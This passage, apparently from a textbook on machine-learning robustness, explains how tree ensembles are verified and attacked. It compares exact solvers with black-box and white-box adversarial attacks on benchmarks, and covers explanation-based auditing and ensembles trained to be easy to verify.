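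The graph also gives a limit on how much work an exact check can take. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues prove that the time is at most

min{O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ)}

where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf from every tree. The second counts regions of the input space. There are at most Kn leaf boxes, and each has two ends along every feature, so the ends cut each feature into roughly 2Kn intervals and the whole space into roughly (2Kn)ᵈ cells.

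With 100 trees of 8 leaves and only two features, the second term is 1,600², or about 2.6 million, although there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to choose the leaves. With two such trees and 100 features, the first term is 64. But with 100 trees and 20 features, the smaller of the two terms is about 10⁶⁴. A check may be much faster than this limit, because a small budget rules out most leaves before the search begins.

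### Stopping before the exact answer

For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues combine the quick check with the exact one. Their method divides the trees into small groups, for example of two, and finds all the cliques within each group. Because the boxes in a clique share a region that is also a box, each clique can act as a leaf of a larger "virtual" tree. The tester then takes the worst leaf of each virtual tree and adds up their values, as in the quick check.

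The result is better than the quick check because it excludes impossible combinations within each group. It may still include impossible combinations across groups, so it can overestimate how far the score might fall. The certified distance can therefore be too small, but never too large.

The tester can then group the virtual trees and repeat the process. If the tester starts with 200 trees and groups them in pairs, eight rounds leave a single virtual tree, and the answer is exact. In the two-tree loan model, one round raises the certified distance from 0.05 to 0.12. Later rounds can take exponentially longer, but the tester can stop after any round and still have a valid certificate.

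In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) criticise this method on three grounds. It has only a few rounds, and each is so much harder than the last that the method soon stalls. Much of the work goes into combinations that don't affect the bound. Unless the method runs to the end, it doesn't produce an input that causes an error.

Their alternative, Veritas, builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time and always extends the one that seems most likely to change the decision. It scores a partial combination by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the value of the worst leaf in each remaining tree, counting only leaves that overlap all the chosen ones. For the loan applicant with a budget of 0.10, the first tree offers two choices. After the −1 leaf, only the second tree's +1.5 leaf is possible, which gives +0.5. After the +1 leaf, the second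 tree's worst possible leaf is −0.5, which also gives +0.5. Neither choice can lead to a refusal, so Veritas could certify the budget before choosing a leaf from the second tree.

Veritas can also give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, which makes it complete some combinations early. A completed combination corresponds to real inputs, so the tester gets upper and lower bounds on the worst score before the search ends. If one of these inputs changes the decision, its distance from the original is an upper bound on r*.

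Parameters can also speed up attacks that find adversarial examples without proving they are the closest ones. Kantchelian and colleagues describe one for the L0 distance. It goes through each tree once, finds every leaf that a change to a single feature could reach, and combines the results across the trees to find the best single change. It makes that change and repeats until the label flips. In the loan example, lowering the income to 0.50 or less flips the label. On a larger model, the attack may change more features than necessary, so it gives only an upper bound on the minimum distance.

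These methods can also be used to check properties that don't involve a small budget. Chen and colleagues' method works for any box of inputs, so a tester can let one feature take any value and fix the rest. For the applicant with an income of 0.62, the possible totals at different levels of debt are +0.5, +2.5 and +0.5, so no level of debt would make the model refuse this applicant. Devos and colleagues extend their search to pairs of inputs, to look for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but get different predictions.

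### The comparison with neural networks

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Like tree ensembles, these networks are made of finitely many pieces and can be checked exactly, but both problems are NP-complete in the worst case. Once the tester fixes which units are on or off, the network is a linear function, and a standard method can quickly determine whether it makes an error in that region. The small network used earlier to illustrate backpropagation has two ReLU units, so it has at most four on/off patterns, but a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

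Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, prove that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Researchers already believed this, but the original proof had gaps, such as assuming that a failing input could always be written briefly enough to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange repair the proof and show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLU units is limited, however, a program can solve it in polynomial time, similar to the result for ensembles with a fixed number of trees.

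A single tree is always easy to check, while a single network may not be. The review *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) lists decision trees among the few kinds of model for which it is easy to find the nearest input with a different decision. Still, comparing one tree with one network is a little unfair, because a network combines many units, much as an ensemble combines many trees.

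The advantage of tree ensembles is therefore practical. Where the same leaves are active, the score is constant, so the tester only has to add up the leaves' values. In a ReLU network, the score still varies inside each region, and the tester has to find its lowest point. Leaf boxes also have sides parallel to the axes, so checking whether they overlap takes only a few comparisons. A network's regions can have slanted sides, like the bars of the triangle, so checking them in pairs isn't enough to show that they all overlap. Tree models also tend to have fewer inputs, because people mostly use them on tabular data rather than images.

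Size can cancel out this advantage. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grew exponentially with model size, and that random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. One response is to train only ensembles that are easy to check, and *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes a type that a program can verify in nearly linear time. Without such restrictions, a small network may well be easier to verify than a large ensemble. A network with ten ReLU units has at most 1,024 activation patterns to check, whereas Kantchelian and colleagues' solver had not finished after a day on an ensemble of 1,000 trees they had trained to resist attacks.

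## How far black-box tests misjudge tree models

Researchers can compute r* exactly for many tree ensembles, so they can measure how much a black-box attack overestimates it. For neural networks, they can usually only compare the attack's estimate with that of a stronger attack.

Chen and colleagues made this comparison in their paper on verifying tree models. They trained boosted trees on nine datasets, with every feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then ran a decision-based attack by Minhao Cheng and colleagues, which uses labels to look for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. For the exact answer they used the integer program. These are the average L∞ distances and the times per input:

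| Dataset | Attack | Exact | Ratio | Attack time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 1.05 | 2.2 s | 0.01 s |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 1.3 | 1.7 s | 0.06 s |
| ijcnn1 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 1.6 | 2.7 s | 4.6 s |
| covtype | 0.058 | 0.028* | 2.1 | 4.8 s | 6 min |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 2.7 | 12 s | 23 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.048 | 0.014* | 3.4 | 12 s | 19 min |
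| HIGGS | 0.015 | 0.0028* | 5.4 | 3.8 s | 68 min |
| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.011* | 6.4 | 11 s | 6 min |
| webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 36 | 5.8 s | 47 s |

The attack's estimate of the change needed to alter the model's decision was nearly right on the breast-cancer dataset, where the ensemble has only four trees. On webspam, a dataset for detecting spam web pages, the typical estimate was 2.7% of a feature's range, when less than 0.1% is enough. On MNIST, the attack's average estimate was about 18 of the 255 brightness steps, while the exact average was about 3.

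Because the exact solver was slow, the figures with an asterisk are averages over 50 inputs, while the others are averages over 500. The MNIST ratio therefore compares different sets of images and may be somewhat off, but the webspam ratio doesn't have this problem.

On the two smallest models, the exact solver was also much faster than the attack. A tester who has the parameters of an ensemble like these has little reason to run a black-box attack.

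### How an attack gets stuck

Attacks that follow the decision boundary rely on small steps, and a tree ensemble can make every small step useless. Suppose a loan model has two trees, one for income and one for savings, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

```
Tree 1:  income ≤ 0.3           −1
         0.3 < income ≤ 0.4     +1
         0.4 < income ≤ 0.7     −1
         income > 0.7           +1

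Tree 2:  savings ≤ 0.6          −0.5
         savings > 0.6          +0.5
```

The model approves an applicant if the sum is positive. It refuses an applicant with an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.2, whose score is −1.5. An income just above 0.3 would bring approval, so r* is 0.1.

A boundary-following attack starts from an input that the model approves, such as (0.9, 0.8), and repeatedly halves the line between that input and the applicant. The model refuses the midpoint, (0.55, 0.5), so the attack searches the half nearer its starting point and reaches the boundary at an income of 0.7. It can then lower the savings to 0.2 and keep the approval, but the model refuses slightly lower incomes, so the attack stops at a distance of 0.5, five times r*. To reach the approvals at incomes between 0.3 and 0.4, it would have to cross a wide strip of refusals.

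An attack can also get stuck when the error regions are connected. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) illustrates this with an example in which the path along the boundary to a nearer error first moves away from the original input, so an attack that accepts only improvements never takes it.

### The leaf-tuple attack

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh propose a white-box attack that moves from leaf to leaf. They call the list of leaves that an input reaches, one in each tree, its leaf tuple. All inputs with the same tuple get the same score and together fill a box, so the attack can calculate which of them is closest to the original input. It works as follows:

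1. Draw 20 random inputs that the model gets wrong and move each one towards the original by halving. Carry out the remaining steps from each of them and keep the best result.
2. Find the input's leaf tuple, and move to the point in its box that is closest to the original.
3. Find the trees whose leaf boxes prevent this point from being closer. Changing the leaf of any other tree can't bring it closer.
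4. For each of these trees, list the other leaves whose boxes overlap the current leaves of all the remaining trees. Each one gives a new tuple that differs in a single leaf.
5. Work out the score of each new tuple by subtracting the old leaf's value and adding the new one's. Discard the tuples that the model gets right.
6. Move to the remaining tuple whose box is closest to the original. Repeat from step 3 until no tuple is closer.

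In the loan example, the attack starts with the leaves for incomes above 0.7 and savings above 0.6. The closest point in their shared box is 0.5 from the applicant. Swapping the first tree's leaf for the one for incomes between 0.3 and 0.4 keeps the score at +1.5 and shortens the distance to 0.4, the gap in savings. Swapping the second tree's leaf lowers the score to +0.5, still an approval, and shortens the distance to 0.1. The attack has then found r* in two swaps, and it stops because no other swap helps.

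The attack is greedy, so in general it gives only an upper bound on r*. It may miss a closer error if reaching it requires starting with a swap that brings the input no closer. Trying two swaps at once would often not help. If each swap would bring the input closer but lower the score enough that the input is no longer misclassified, making both lowers the score even further. When the attack gets stuck, it randomly nudges some features to escape, for up to 300 attempts.

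Each move takes little computation. On MNIST, where 400 trees decide between any two digits, the attack considered about 368 new tuples per move, which takes roughly as much work as running the model once. It made about 160 moves before stopping. By comparison, the two decision-based attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested use 100 to 632 queries per step.

One of these was SignOPT, a later version of Cheng's attack, and the other was HopSkipJump (HSJA). They also tested Cube, a black-box attack from Andriushchenko and Hein, which sets a few randomly chosen features to the edge of the budget and keeps the change if the model's margin falls. The results for ordinary boosted trees on MNIST were:

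| Method | What it uses | Average L∞ distance | Multiple of exact | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT | Labels | 0.195 | 13.93 | 3.7 s |
| HSJA | Labels | 0.117 | 8.36 | 1.8 or 28.7 s |
| Cube | Scores | 0.056 | 4 | 4.4 s |
| Leaf-tuple attack | Parameters | 0.029 | 2.07 | 0.237 s |
| Exact solver | Parameters | 0.014 | 1 | 375 s |

(The paper gives HSJA's time as 1.8 seconds in the text and 28.7 in a table, where a note says that it fluctuated.)

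The leaf-tuple attack was about 1,600 times faster than the exact solver. Its estimate was much better than those of the black-box attacks, but still twice the true distance. It did better on HIGGS, a physics dataset, where it matched the exact average to three decimal places in 0.036 seconds per input, compared with 52 minutes for the exact solver.

Again, the exact MNIST figure comes from 50 images and the others from 500. Zhang and colleagues used the models that Chen and colleagues had trained, but they report an exact average of 0.014 for MNIST, while Chen and colleagues report 0.011. With the lower figure, SignOPT's multiple would be almost 18. The precise multiples are therefore uncertain, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the differences between the methods.

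### Distorted comparisons

An evaluator may care more about which of two models is more robust than about the exact distance. An attack can get this ranking wrong because the factor by which it overestimates r* varies widely between models. In these experiments, the factor was often largest for the most fragile models.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked models trained with a robust method, which chooses each threshold by considering the worst change an attacker could make. These are the average L∞ distances on MNIST:

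| Method | Ordinary model | Robustly trained model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6-fold |
| HSJA | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3-fold |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3-fold |
| Leaf-tuple attack | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10-fold |
| Exact solver | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19-fold |

Robust training increased the true distance about 19-fold, but SignOPT's estimates show less than a threefold increase. Cube overestimated the distance by only 10% for the robust model but by a factor of four for the ordinary one. Even the leaf-tuple attack shows only about half of the improvement.

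The sample sizes differ here too. The attacks ran on 500 images for the ordinary model and 5,000 for the robust one, while the exact solver ran on 50 for the ordinary model and 500 or 1,000 for the robust one. Sample size can affect the average. On ijcnn1, the leaf-tuple attack averaged 0.038 for the robust model with 500 inputs and 0.025 with 5,000. But on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues also report an exact average of 0.278 for the robust model on 50 images, the same sample size as for the ordinary model. The increase is then about 20-fold, so sample size doesn't explain the result.

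The webspam results of Chen and colleagues avoid the problem because every average covers 500 inputs. Robust training raised the exact distance from 0.00076 to 0.015, about 20-fold. The distance found by Cheng's attack rose from 0.027 to 0.048, less than twofold.

Black-box attacks can also rank models in the wrong order of robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Cube's average distance was 0.038 for boosted trees and 0.036 for a random forest, which makes the boosted trees look slightly more robust. The exact distances are 0.013 and 0.032, so the forest is about two and a half times as robust. For telling handwritten 2s from 6s, Cube's averages were 0.143 for the boosted trees and 0.135 for the forest, while the exact distances are 0.065 and 0.121. The leaf-tuple attack correctly ranked the forest as more robust in both cases. The forest averages cover only 100 inputs,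 but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### A white-box attack that found fewer errors

Having the parameters doesn't guarantee a better attack. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, tried to make gradient attacks work on trees by smoothing them. At each node, their smoothed version sends an input partly down both branches, and the share that goes to the side for high values is

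sigmoid((x − v) / τσ)

where x is the feature's value, v is the threshold and σ is the feature's standard deviation. The sigmoid function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along the path to it, and the tree's output is the weighted sum of its leaf values. This output changes smoothly with the input, so it has a gradient that an attack can follow.

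The temperature τ controls the amount of smoothing. Suppose the threshold for income is 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.2 and an applicant has an income of 0.62. With τ = 0.1, 99.8% of the applicant goes to the high side. With τ = 0.01, the share is so close to 100% that the gradient almost vanishes, as it does in the original tree. With τ = 1, the share is only 65%. The gradient is then useful, but it comes from a rather different model, so an input that fools the smoothed model may not fool the real one. Castiglione and colleagues found that the best temperature depended on the dataset, so they tried several for each.

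They compared their attack with two score-based ones. NES estimates the gradient from the model's scores on inputs with random noise added. GenAttack is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of changed inputs, combines the most successful and adds random mutations. They set the perturbation budget for each feature according to its distribution in the training data. With ε = 0.2, an attack could move an applicant's income from the median to anywhere between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

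On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, an XGBoost model had an accuracy of about 75% before attack. At ε = 0.2, its accuracy fell to 42.29% under the white-box attack, and to 41.49% and 25.39% under two black-box attacks, NES and GenAttack. An evaluator who relied on the white-box result would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 16.9 percentage points.

The result comes from three rounds of cross-validation with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points, so it is less certain than it looks. GenAttack's advantage was also unusually large here. On a random forest trained on the same data, the white-box attack left 44.80% and GenAttack left 42.90%. On the other datasets, the two attacks were usually within a percentage point of each other.

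Castiglione and colleagues improved the white-box attack by adding random noise to one feature at a time, which helped it leave flat areas where the gradient was useless. This lowered the XGBoost figure to 36.28%, still well above GenAttack's.

The smoothed attack's main advantage was speed. It was over ten times faster than NES and over 100 times faster than GenAttack. However, Castiglione and colleagues measured these times on random forests, where the attacks found similar numbers of errors, not on the XGBoost models, where GenAttack sometimes found many more.

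A tester with the parameters could also have run GenAttack, and Castiglione and colleagues warn that their test can miss weaknesses. True robust accuracy may also be below 25.39%. An exact solver might have been fast enough to find the true figure, since the one Zhang and colleagues used took about 27 seconds per input on a webspam model of 100 boosted trees.

### Access or algorithm?

These comparisons share a weakness because the attacks differ in algorithm as well as access. The leaf-tuple attack uses the model's parameters and SignOPT does not, but they also differ in how they search and where they start. In the main experiments, SignOPT and HSJA started from one input, while Cube and the leaf-tuple attack started from 20. Zhang and colleagues later gave all four attacks between 1 and 40 starting points. They report that the leaf-tuple attack needed only a few and could be orders of magnitude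 faster, so the starting points probably don't explain the whole gap.

The choice of algorithm matters even when access stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tried three white-box searches on MNIST. One that tried every leaf of every tree reached an average L2 distance of 0.081 but took 2.37 seconds per image. The leaf-tuple attack, without its random nudges, reached 0.108 in about a tenth of a second. A cruder search, which moved one feature at a time just past the edge of the current box, did worse, at 0.229. In the loan example, this cruder search would get stuck at an income of 0.7, like the boundary-following attack.

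A poor white-box algorithm can be worse than any of the black-box ones. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) describe an exact attack that checks every region where the model's output is constant. Large ensembles have too many regions for this, so they also propose a faster version. It takes the differently labelled training examples closest to the input, finds the region around each one, and moves the input to the nearest point in any of these regions. This version needs both the parameters and the training data.

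When Zhang and colleagues tested the faster version on breast-cancer, it came within about 11% of the exact distance and beat all three black-box attacks. On MNIST, its average distance was 0.983, so it typically changed at least one pixel almost from black to white. The regions in a large ensemble are probably so small that the nearest point in a region is hardly closer than the training example itself. After robust training, the attack's average distance on MNIST fell to 0.690, which would imply that the model had become less robust, although its true robustness had increased about 19-fold.

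Black-box results depend just as much on the algorithm. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested three black-box attacks on an XGBoost model that detects phishing links. Accuracy, averaged over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, was 0.362 under the Square Attack, 0.653 under HopSkipJump and 0.980 under ZOO, which barely lowered accuracy. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one feature slightly, which rarely moves the input to a different leaf. It had about 980 queries per input at each budget, compared with 150 for the Square Attack, and giving it ten times as many steps didn't help. The difference between these two black-box attacks is larger than many of the gaps between levels of access.

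Which model looked better also depended on the attack. On UNSW-NB15, a dataset of network traffic, the random forest did slightly better than XGBoost under HopSkipJump (0.844 against 0.806) but clearly worse under the Square Attack (0.184 against 0.299). The study included no exact solver, so even the lowest figures may overestimate robustness.

Other recent studies of tabular models provide little evidence about the effect of access. *TabAttackBench* covers only white-box attacks, most of them designed for images. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a decision-based attack that succeeded on 96.42% of inputs for XGBoost and 96.89% for a random forest on a dataset of forest types. High success rates show that predicted labels are often enough to find errors, but they don't measure how close the attack's changes are to the smallest that would cause an error.

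The fairest recent test of access is probably the one by Zaro on the network-traffic detectors described earlier, because the two one-feature searches differ mainly in whether they read the model's thresholds. At a budget of 0.2, a random forest still detected 99.8% of attacks under the score-based search and 99.7% under the threshold search. For XGBoost, both figures were 99.7%. An exact search certified at least 99.8% for the forest and 100.0% for XGBoost. (Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on the same inputs, so the tests presumably used slightly different traffic or constraints.)

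Here the black-box estimate was about right, possibly because the attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features. Zaro suggests, but has not checked, that many of the trees' thresholds apply to the other 40. With a larger budget of 0.5, the score-based search found errors in the forest's output for 0.2% of the traffic and the threshold search for 0.7%, while the exact search put the true share between 0.7% and 1.2%. The black-box search therefore missed most of the errors, though there were very few.

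The experiments suggest that parameters help a tester find closer errors in large tree ensembles, but only with an algorithm that uses them well. The evidence is fairly good, because even the crude one-feature search averaged an L2 distance of 0.229 on MNIST, compared with 1.20 for SignOPT. Part of this advantage comes from effort, since a patient black-box tester who sees scores could locate many of the thresholds by repeated halving and then run a similar search.

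Checking the answer depends more firmly on access. Zaro's score-based search gave nearly the right figure for the traffic detectors, while Cheng's attack gave a figure for webspam that was 36 times too high. A tester with only the attack results could not have reliably told which figure was close to correct.

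## What "easier to audit" means for tree models

Tree models have a reputation for being easier to audit than neural networks. That could mean any of four things:

- A person can read the model and follow how it reaches a decision.
- A tester can quickly find inputs that make it err.
- A program can quickly prove that no change within a budget makes it err, if that is true.
- The model is robust, so only a large change makes it err.

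Only the robustness claim is about how the model behaves. The others are about how much work the auditor has to do, and an auditor may find within seconds that the model is fragile.

Suppose a loan model approves every applicant with a scaled income above 0.50 and refuses everyone else. Anyone can read this model, and a single subtraction gives r* for any applicant, which finds the nearest change of decision and proves that none is closer. If most applicants have incomes between 0.49 and 0.51, the model is fragile for nearly all of them. The same model is just as easy to audit but very robust if their incomes cluster around 0.1 and 0.9 instead.

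A model can also be robust to every change in its input and still be useless. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* gives the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. This is why robust accuracy counts only inputs that the model labels correctly.

### Accurate but brittle ensembles

Kantchelian and colleagues compared the robustness of seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They picked 100 test images that all the models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would flip a model's decision, under each of the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances.

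| Model | Error on ordinary images | How they measured r* |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (two versions) | 1.5% | Exactly |
| 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | Exactly |
| Random forest of 80 trees | 0.20% | Exactly |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | Exactly |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Upper bound from an attack |
| Support vector machine | 0.25% | Upper bound from an attack |

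The boosted trees and the random forest were the least robust by all four distance measures. The logistic regressions made at least six times as many mistakes on ordinary images, but fooling them took larger changes.

The comparison with the neural network and the support vector machine is less reliable. An attack can only overestimate r*, so those two models may look more robust than they are, whereas the distances for the linear models are exact. The network also had only 150 hidden units, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how tree ensembles compare with modern networks.

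Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to make the boosted trees more robust. In each training round, a fast attack changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image, choosing the changes that most worsened the model's prediction. The next tree was trained on both the original and the altered images, with the correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, training had used more than 11 million altered images, and the model's error on ordinary images was 0.20%. The model was now the most robust in the comparison under the L0 distance, but significantly weaker than the original boosted trees under L1, L2 and L∞.

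A model can easily become more robust under one distance and less robust under another. Suppose one model returns "6" if a single pixel is brighter than 0.50, and that pixel has a brightness of 0.90 in a given image. An attacker needs to change only that pixel, but has to darken it by 0.40. A second model takes a majority vote among 101 other pixels, using the same threshold, and each of them has a brightness of 0.51 in the same image. The attacker has to change 51 pixels, but only has to darken each by 0.01. Training against changes to a few pixels favours the second model, which is much weaker under L∞.

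The exact solver did not finish on the hardened trees, so Kantchelian and colleagues used the smallest changes it found in an hour, which give upper bounds on r*. The losses in robustness under L1, L2 and L∞ are reliable, because even these upper bounds were lower than the exact distances for the original trees. The gain under L0 is less certain, since a longer search might have found smaller changes. If the gain is real, the model that was hardest to check was also the most robust to changes in a few pixels.

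### Small trees that anyone can read

An ensemble of 1,000 trees is too large to read usefully, but a small tree might do better. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, using data about rearrests, credit-card defaults and loan repayment. They first turned every feature into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person's income exceeds some threshold. For each dataset, they then collected the "Rashomon set", all the trees that score nearly as well as the best one. The score combines a tree's error with a penalty for each leaf, which keeps the trees small.

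The attacker targeted each tree separately and could change one answer per person. The attack had no effect on one tree for the credit-card data. Every other tree across the three datasets lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy, so a tree that was right for 70% of people would be right for at most 10% under attack.

The penalty on leaves probably explains much of this. If two leaves below the same node have the same label, merging them removes a leaf without changing any prediction, so good sparse trees contain few such pairs. Most neighbouring leaves therefore have opposite labels, and changing the one feature that separates them flips the decision.

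Rule lists, which are even easier to read, have a similar weakness. A rule list checks its rules in order and returns the answer of the first one that applies. If the first rule is "refuse anyone with an earlier default", an attacker can get any applicant refused by changing that one entry. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that a rule list is unlikely to be robust unless one label is much more common than the other.

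However, one changed answer can reflect a large change in the data. If the question is whether an income exceeds 50,000, the answer changes when an income rises from 49,999 to 50,001 or from 10,000 to 90,000. The experiment treats these changes as equal. It shows that the trees rely on very few facts about each person, but not that a slight error in the data would usually change the decision.

Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping many near-optimal trees and switching to another when someone attacks the current one. These sets of near-optimal trees, called Rashomon sets, contained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees per dataset in their main experiment. An attack on the best tree usually did less damage to trees whose predictions differed more often from the best tree's. In a test with ten image classifiers, an attack reduced the accuracy of the model it targeted from 97% to 44%, while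 the other nine averaged 62%, so switching recovered about a third of the lost accuracy.

This helps only until the attacker obtains the new model. Each sparse tree was fragile when attacked directly, so an evaluator who follows the open-design principle and assumes the attacker knows which tree is running would find little improvement. Publishing more of the trees also makes it easier to reconstruct the training data.

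### Explanations as partial access

Auditors sometimes get more than a model's answers but less than its parameters. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who sends inputs to a model's owner and receives a label and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as sex, meaning that two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different labels.

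Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of such inputs. By the same calculation as for random searches for failures, if a share ε of all pairs get different labels, finding one with probability 1 − δ takes about

(1/ε) · log(1/δ)

pairs.

With a decision tree, the owner can explain each answer by listing the thresholds on the path from the top node to the leaf. The auditor then works as follows:

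1. Send any input and read its path. If the path tests the feature, report that the tree uses it.
2. Otherwise, pick a node on the path and change the input so that it takes the other branch there.
3. If the changed input would follow a path already seen, try random inputs until one would follow a new path.
4. Send the new input and read its path. Repeat until the feature appears or no paths are left.

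Each query reveals a new path, so the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes. Yadav and colleagues ran this procedure 1,000 times on each of several trees. These are the averages for trees of depth 15:

| Dataset | Feature | Nodes | Nodes that test the feature | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Gender | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
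| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

The path-based auditor reports a feature that the tree tests even if the feature never changes the label, for example because both branches lead to the same answer. Random testing does not report such a feature. Part of the difference in queries may therefore arise because the path-based auditor has an easier task.

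These averages also apply only when the tree uses the feature. To report that the tree never uses it, the auditor has to see every path, which takes about 500 queries for the credit tree. Each path reveals the parameters along one branch, so by then the auditor has reconstructed the whole tree and can compute r* exactly for any input.

An auditor learns different amounts from other types of explanation. For a linear model, one counterfactual explanation (the nearest input with a different label) is enough to determine whether a feature matters, because the difference between that input and the original is proportional to the weights. An anchor explanation gives a box of inputs around x, nearly all of which get the same label as x. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from anchors beyond the label, although typical anchors more than halved the number of queries in one experiment with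 linear models.

If the explanations are true, the distance to a counterfactual is r*, and a box in which every input gets the same label works as a certificate. But the auditor has to trust the owner to give true explanations. One more query can confirm that the counterfactual gets a different label, which makes its distance an upper bound on r*. Proving that no closer input gets a different label is the ordinary verification problem. Checking anchors by sampling can take more queries than random testing without explanations, so Yadav and colleagues recommend random testing if the owner is likely to lie. An owner could also answer every query from a different model, which no auditor could detect from the answers alone.

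Yadav and colleagues call a property "testable" if any two models that give the same label to every input must also have the same value for that property. Robustness is testable because r* depends only on the labels. Readability and proof time aren't, since they can differ between a tree with one threshold and an ensemble of 1,000 trees that give the same label to every input. The word is a little misleading, because determining a testable property may still take infinitely many queries, as r* generally does by the finite-query argument.

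### Ensembles trained to be easy to check

A model's owner can also make verification easier by restricting what the training program may build. Exact checks on ensembles are hard because the trees share features, so an attack on one tree can rule out an attack on another, as with debt in the two-tree loan model. A large ensemble may have a huge number of these conflicts.

*Verifiable Learning* avoids the conflicts by requiring that thresholds on the same feature in different trees differ by more than twice the budget. An attack can move a feature by at most the budget in either direction, a range of twice the budget, so the feature can't reach thresholds from two different trees. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features and never interfere. The paper calls such ensembles "large-spread". The two-tree loan model meets the condition only for budgets below 0.05, because its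 debt thresholds are 0.10 apart.

In the 2023 version, every tree casts one vote. To check an input, the verifier finds the smallest change that turns each tree's vote, sorts these changes by size, and combines the smallest ones until they make a majority. With 101 trees, it combines 51. If the result exceeds the budget, no attack within the budget can succeed. For N nodes and m trees, this takes time proportional to

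N + m log m

and the answer is exact for every distance considered here.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosted trees, which add up leaf values instead of counting votes. For a large-spread ensemble under an L∞ budget, adding up each tree's worst reachable leaf gives the exact worst-case score, because a single input within the budget reaches all of those leaves. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

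The problem remains NP-hard under L0, L1 and L2 budgets, even for large-spread boosted trees. When every tree has one vote, the attacker flips the votes that require the smallest perturbations. In a boosted ensemble, leaves also differ in how much they affect the score, so the attacker must weigh each leaf's effect against the perturbation needed to reach it. Choosing the best combination is a version of the knapsack problem. Calzavara and colleagues give a method that is still fast in practice, especially when the attacker can change only a few features.

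Ordinary training doesn't produce large-spread ensembles. In the 2023 experiments, any two trees from an ordinary random forest broke the condition, because the trees reused the same thresholds on the same important features. The training program therefore selects trees with few conflicts and moves their thresholds apart. The boosted version adds trees one at a time and forbids thresholds too close to those in earlier trees.

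This restriction can reduce accuracy. The table compares ordinary ensembles with large-spread ones at the largest L∞ budget each paper tested on each dataset. The forests have 101 trees. A range means the verifier ran out of time on some inputs.

| Model and task | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
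| Forest, 2s and 6s | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Forest, T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Forest, malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Forest, web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Boosted, 2s and 6s | 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| Boosted, T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Boosted, web spam | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |

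The forests lost up to ten percentage points of accuracy. On web spam, the forest lost nine points and gained one point of robust accuracy, which looks like a poor trade unless the owner particularly values the proof. The boosted ensembles lost no accuracy under L∞ budgets and at most three points under L0 and L1.

Most of the large-spread models in the table are also more robust, but the restriction doesn't guarantee this. With an L1 budget of 0.15, the large-spread boosted model for T-shirts and dresses had 66% robust accuracy, compared with 72% for the ordinary one. On web spam, an attacker who could change any three features reduced the large-spread model's accuracy from 96% to 79%. A program took two seconds to check 500 inputs under this attack and prove that the model often fails.

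Large-spread models can be much faster to check than ordinary boosted ensembles. For T-shirts and dresses, checking 500 images at the largest L∞ budget took 4 seconds with the large-spread model and 3,448 seconds with an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The web-spam check took 2 seconds with the large-spread model and 902 with an ordinary ensemble. But some ordinary ensembles are also easy to check. On the digits, at the smallest L∞ budget, the ordinary ensemble took 1 second and the large-spread model took 13.

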